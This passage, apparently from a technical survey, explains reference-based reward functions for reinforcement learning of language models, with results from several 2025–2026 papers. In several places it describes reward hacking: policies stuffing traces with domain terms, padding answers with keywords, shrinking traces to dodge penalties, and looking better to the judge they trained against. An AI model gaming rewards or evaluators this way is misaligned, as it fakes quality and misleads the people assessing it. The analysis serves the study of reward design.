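Jung and colleagues tested this by rewarding the answer for its similarity to a reference. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL Instruct, averaged over questions.

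| Training | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 25.6 |
| SFT | 29.8 | 24.9 |
| GRPO | 29.1 | 28.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 33.5 | 24.8 |

Starting with SFT made the model much better on familiar datasets but eliminated the gain on unfamiliar ones. The older Qwen2.5-VL showed the same pattern, with a smaller gain on familiar data. SFT may have taught the model how these datasets phrase their answers, so that more of its outputs could earn the similarity reward. The explanations used in SFT may also have taught it reasoning habits that suited only those datasets, as Jung and colleagues believe.

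### Mathematics and enforced reasoning

BLEU's agreement with human preferences also varies with the subject. Chang and colleagues sorted about 18,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons by topic and used answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code, and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. They think the poor results are mainly because equivalent expressions can look different, and add that their software may split equations badly.

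For example, suppose the reference is "The answer is 1/2". The correct "The answer is 0.5" and the wrong "The answer is 1/3" each share three of four words with it. If the software splits fractions at the slash, the wrong answer shares five of six units, because "1" and "/" now match as well. Comparing expressions part by part therefore gives this mistake more credit.

In their instruction-following experiments, Chang and colleagues also had the model reason before it answered. They added a prompt and a format reward for the markers around its reasoning, doubled the maximum length to 1,024 tokens, and computed BLEU only on the final answer. They trained on the same 1,000 hard instructions as before.

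| Benchmark | BLEU reward | BLEU reward with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.0 | 68.0 |
| ArenaHard, first version | 30.9 | 24.0 |
| ArenaHard, second version | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| WildBench | 64.0 | 59.6 |
| Average | 45.3 | 38.6 |

Scores fell on every benchmark, and by four-fifths on the harder version of ArenaHard. Chang and colleagues cite evidence that writing out steps helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems and can hurt elsewhere. BLEU may add to the problem, because it rewards a trace only if the trace leads to an answer worded more like the reference, and careful thinking about what a user needs has little effect on that. The team didn't repeat the experiment with a reward model, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation accounts for the drop.

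### Counting the facts in a trace

Rewarding only the final answer gives every part of the reasoning trace the same credit. If the answer is right, training makes every sentence more likely, including mistakes that didn't affect the answer. Comparing the trace with a reference can assign credit more specifically, but it requires some record of what good reasoning contains.

One source of reference reasoning is a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts. A chain of links might run from a disease to the organ it damages, then to a symptom and a drug. For a question that requires every link, the chain outlines the reasoning. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) uses such chains to train a medical model. It argues that rewarding length or agreement with expert-written answers fails to capture how the facts have to combine. The model trains on chains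 of one to three links and is tested on questions that need two to five, to see whether it can handle longer chains than it trained on.

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) spells out a reward of this kind. Let $P$ be the set of concepts in the chain and $T$ the set of words in the trace. The main quantity is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|T \cap P|}{|P|},$$

the share of the chain's concepts that the trace mentions. This is ROUGE-1 recall restricted to the words that matter. It ignores "in" and "and", which had earned so much for the summarizers trained on ROUGE, and it counts each concept once, so repeating a name doesn't raise it. But it is still recall, and a trace that lists every medical term it can think of would score well.

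The paper adds three safeguards. A trace receives no reward unless it mentions at least two of the concepts, repetitive text lowers the reward, and the reward is zero if the final answer is wrong. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) also rewards coverage only when the answer is correct. Its basic reward is +0.1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so most of the incentive for a good trace comes from coverage.

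Rewarding only correct answers stops a policy from earning reward for a wrong answer that uses the right vocabulary. This safeguard is less effective on easy questions. If every answer in a group is correct, the answers' rewards differ only in coverage, and GRPO's normalization magnifies even small differences. Once the policy has mastered a question, further training on it therefore mainly teaches the policy to name more concepts. The safeguard is also weaker on multiple-choice questions, because a trace that lists terms and then guesses among four options still gets the reward a quarter of the time.

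Coverage also ignores the relations between concepts. "The drug causes the disease" and "the drug treats the disease" mention the same two concepts. Checking the final answer catches an error like confusing the two statements only if the error changes the answer.

### Aligning a trace with a reference trace

*Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) compares whole reasoning traces by meaning. A search algorithm first produces reference traces for six sets of questions about medical images. During GRPO, an encoder turns each sentence of the model's trace and the reference trace into a vector. A reward based on how closely the two sequences of vectors align is added to the usual reward for an exactly matching answer.

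The traces may have different numbers of sentences, so the method aligns them with dynamic time warping, a technique that can stretch either sequence. If $d(i,j)$ is the distance between sentence $i$ of the trace and sentence $j$ of the reference, the standard version computes

$$D(i,j) = d(i,j) + \min\big(D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\big).$$

$D(i,j)$ is the distance accumulated by the best alignment up to position $i$ in one sequence and $j$ in the other, and its value at the end of both sequences is the total distance. The alignment can move forward in one sequence while staying in place in the other, but it can never go back.

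Suppose a reference trace has three steps, A, B and C, and the distance is 0 between identical steps and 1 between different ones.

| Trace | Distance from A, B, C |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 0 |
| A, C | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2 |

Stating the same step three times adds nothing to the distance, because all three copies align with the same reference step. Swapping two steps adds more than leaving one out. That is sensible if one step depends on the other, but not if they are separate observations, such as a shadow on the lung and a raised temperature, which a doctor could mention in either order. Dividing the distance by the length of the alignment, as some versions do, would reward repetition, because the extra matches lower the average.

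In the paper's experiments, adding this reward to exact match improved the accuracy of the final answers on all six sets of questions. This is good evidence for a similarity reward, because accuracy doesn't depend on how closely the trace follows its reference. The traces also scored higher for semantic quality, but that is close to what the reward measures. Exact match probably matters to the result. A sentence that places the shadow in the right lung instead of the left has nearly the same embedding, so the error would hardly lower the alignment score, while a wrong final answer would lose the point for exact match.

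Jung and colleagues' judge avoids some of these problems. It accepts a sentence that departs from the reference explanation but still supports the right answer, and it can distinguish left from right. However, it requires a call to a commercial model for each output. In one training run, the calls for some 107,000 outputs cost about $200, whereas using an encoder or a word count would have cost almost nothing.

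### Code patches and expert steps

Software provides a stricter test, because a program either works or doesn't. In *SWE-RL* (2025), Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported bugs. The model reads the report and the relevant code, reasons, and writes a patch. An output in the wrong format gets −1. Otherwise the reward is the textual similarity between its patch and the one that the project's developers accepted:

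$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{m+n},$$

where $M$ is the number of characters in matching blocks and $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two texts. It has the same form as the F1 score, with characters in place of words.

This score can be misleading for code, just as ROUGE can be for medical terms. If the accepted patch contains the line `if age >= 18:`, the line `if age < 18:` has a similarity of 0.88 even though it does the opposite, while the equivalent line `if not age < 18:` scores 0.76.

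Training nevertheless produced a model that fixed 41.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, where tests decide whether a patch works. The system wrote many patches for each issue and chose one, so 41.0% isn't the success rate of a single attempt. The graded reward worked better than one given only for an exact copy of the accepted patch. The model also improved in areas it hadn't trained on, including mathematics, while a version trained with supervised fine-tuning got worse on average. The crude similarity score thus improved something it doesn't measure, perhaps partly because real patches are often short and have to fit the surrounding code, which leaves fewer correct alternatives than a summary has.

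*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Deng, Hsu and colleagues, applies the same kind of similarity to single steps. It breaks an expert's solution into actions and trains the model to produce each action given the earlier ones. The model can reason freely before each action, but the reward depends only on how closely the action resembles the expert's. This helps with problems so hard that the model never reaches the right answer. A checker then gives every output zero, which leaves GRPO with no training signal, while similarity still separates a promising step from a poor one. The best results came from training with the similarity reward first and then with a checker for the final answer. As in MIXER, the reference helps the model with the part of the task that it can't yet do alone.

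### Checkers, likelihoods and rubrics

When a reliable checker exists, similarity helps mostly by providing a signal when the checker gives none. The checker ranks the two pneumonia answers correctly, and the wording of the model's reasoning doesn't affect the reward. Similarity can still compete in some settings. Models trained with Jelassi and colleagues' energy-based fine-tuning, which matches embeddings of short continuations, solved slightly more coding problems than models trained with the tests as the reward. In medicine, however, studies of open answers rarely include a training run that uses a good checker, such as a language model that decides whether two diagnoses agree.

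Another approach uses the reference without comparing texts. It rewards a trace by how probable the reference answer becomes once the model has written that trace:

$$r(z) = p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_t p_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_1, \dots, y^*_{t-1}, x, z),$$

where $z$ is the trace and $y^*$ the reference answer. Take a trace that concludes that the disease is in the left lung. The model might then give the four words of "left lower lobe pneumonia" probabilities of 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, for a reward of 0.69. After a trace that points to the right lung, the probability of "left" might fall to 0.05, and the reward falls to 0.04.

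The decisive word now has a large effect, because one small factor shrinks the whole product. The same word would barely change BERTScore, which averages over words. The model's own phrasing also matters less. A trace that mentions an infection at the base of the left lung still makes the reference answer likely, although the two share few words.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, trained models on a reward of this kind. These models matched or outperformed models trained with a separate answer-checking model on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics. The test answers can be marked right or wrong, so the result doesn't depend on the likelihood used as the reward.

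Multiplying the word probabilities works poorly for long references. A 100-word answer in which every word has a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of about 0.00003, and small changes in the probabilities of a few words can change it a lot. *RLPR* (2025) averages the word probabilities instead. In the pneumonia example this gives 0.91 and 0.70, so the right trace still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin. Likelihood also doesn't reward a good answer that the reference doesn't contain. If the reference recommends chess as a hobby, a thoughtful case for rock climbing lowers the reward.

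A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a program or a language model checks each item. The items can include facts from the reference without requiring its wording. Jiang and colleagues' somewhat rubric-like reward for keywords and style beat both BLEU and a reward model on all three of their starting models. For the X-ray, a rubric could check separately whether the answer names an infection, the left lung and the lower part, so the paraphrase would pass all three checks and the wrong answer would fail one.

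Policies also exploit rubrics. When Jiang and colleagues' reward counted keywords without a limit on length, the model wrote extremely long answers to fit more of them in. Jung and colleagues found that a rubric can also make outputs too short. Their judge applies a two-item rubric to every sentence of a trace, and in one comparison they used it with CAPO, an existing method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each invalid sentence. The model cut its traces to an average of 1.4 sentences. If a fifth of sentences are invalid, a ten-sentence trace incurs two penalties on average and a 1.4-sentence trace incurs 0.28, so the model can reduce its penalties by writing less, even if its reasoning doesn't improve.

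Training against a particular judge can also make results look better when that judge evaluates them. With GPT-5-mini, which supplied the reward, as the judge, the share of traces whose first mistake came early was 21.6% under ordinary GRPO and 13.4% under MRPO. The share fell from 24.1% to 19.4% with GPT-5.4, which was not used in training, and from 23.3% to 16.7% with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The improvement was largest with GPT-5-mini.
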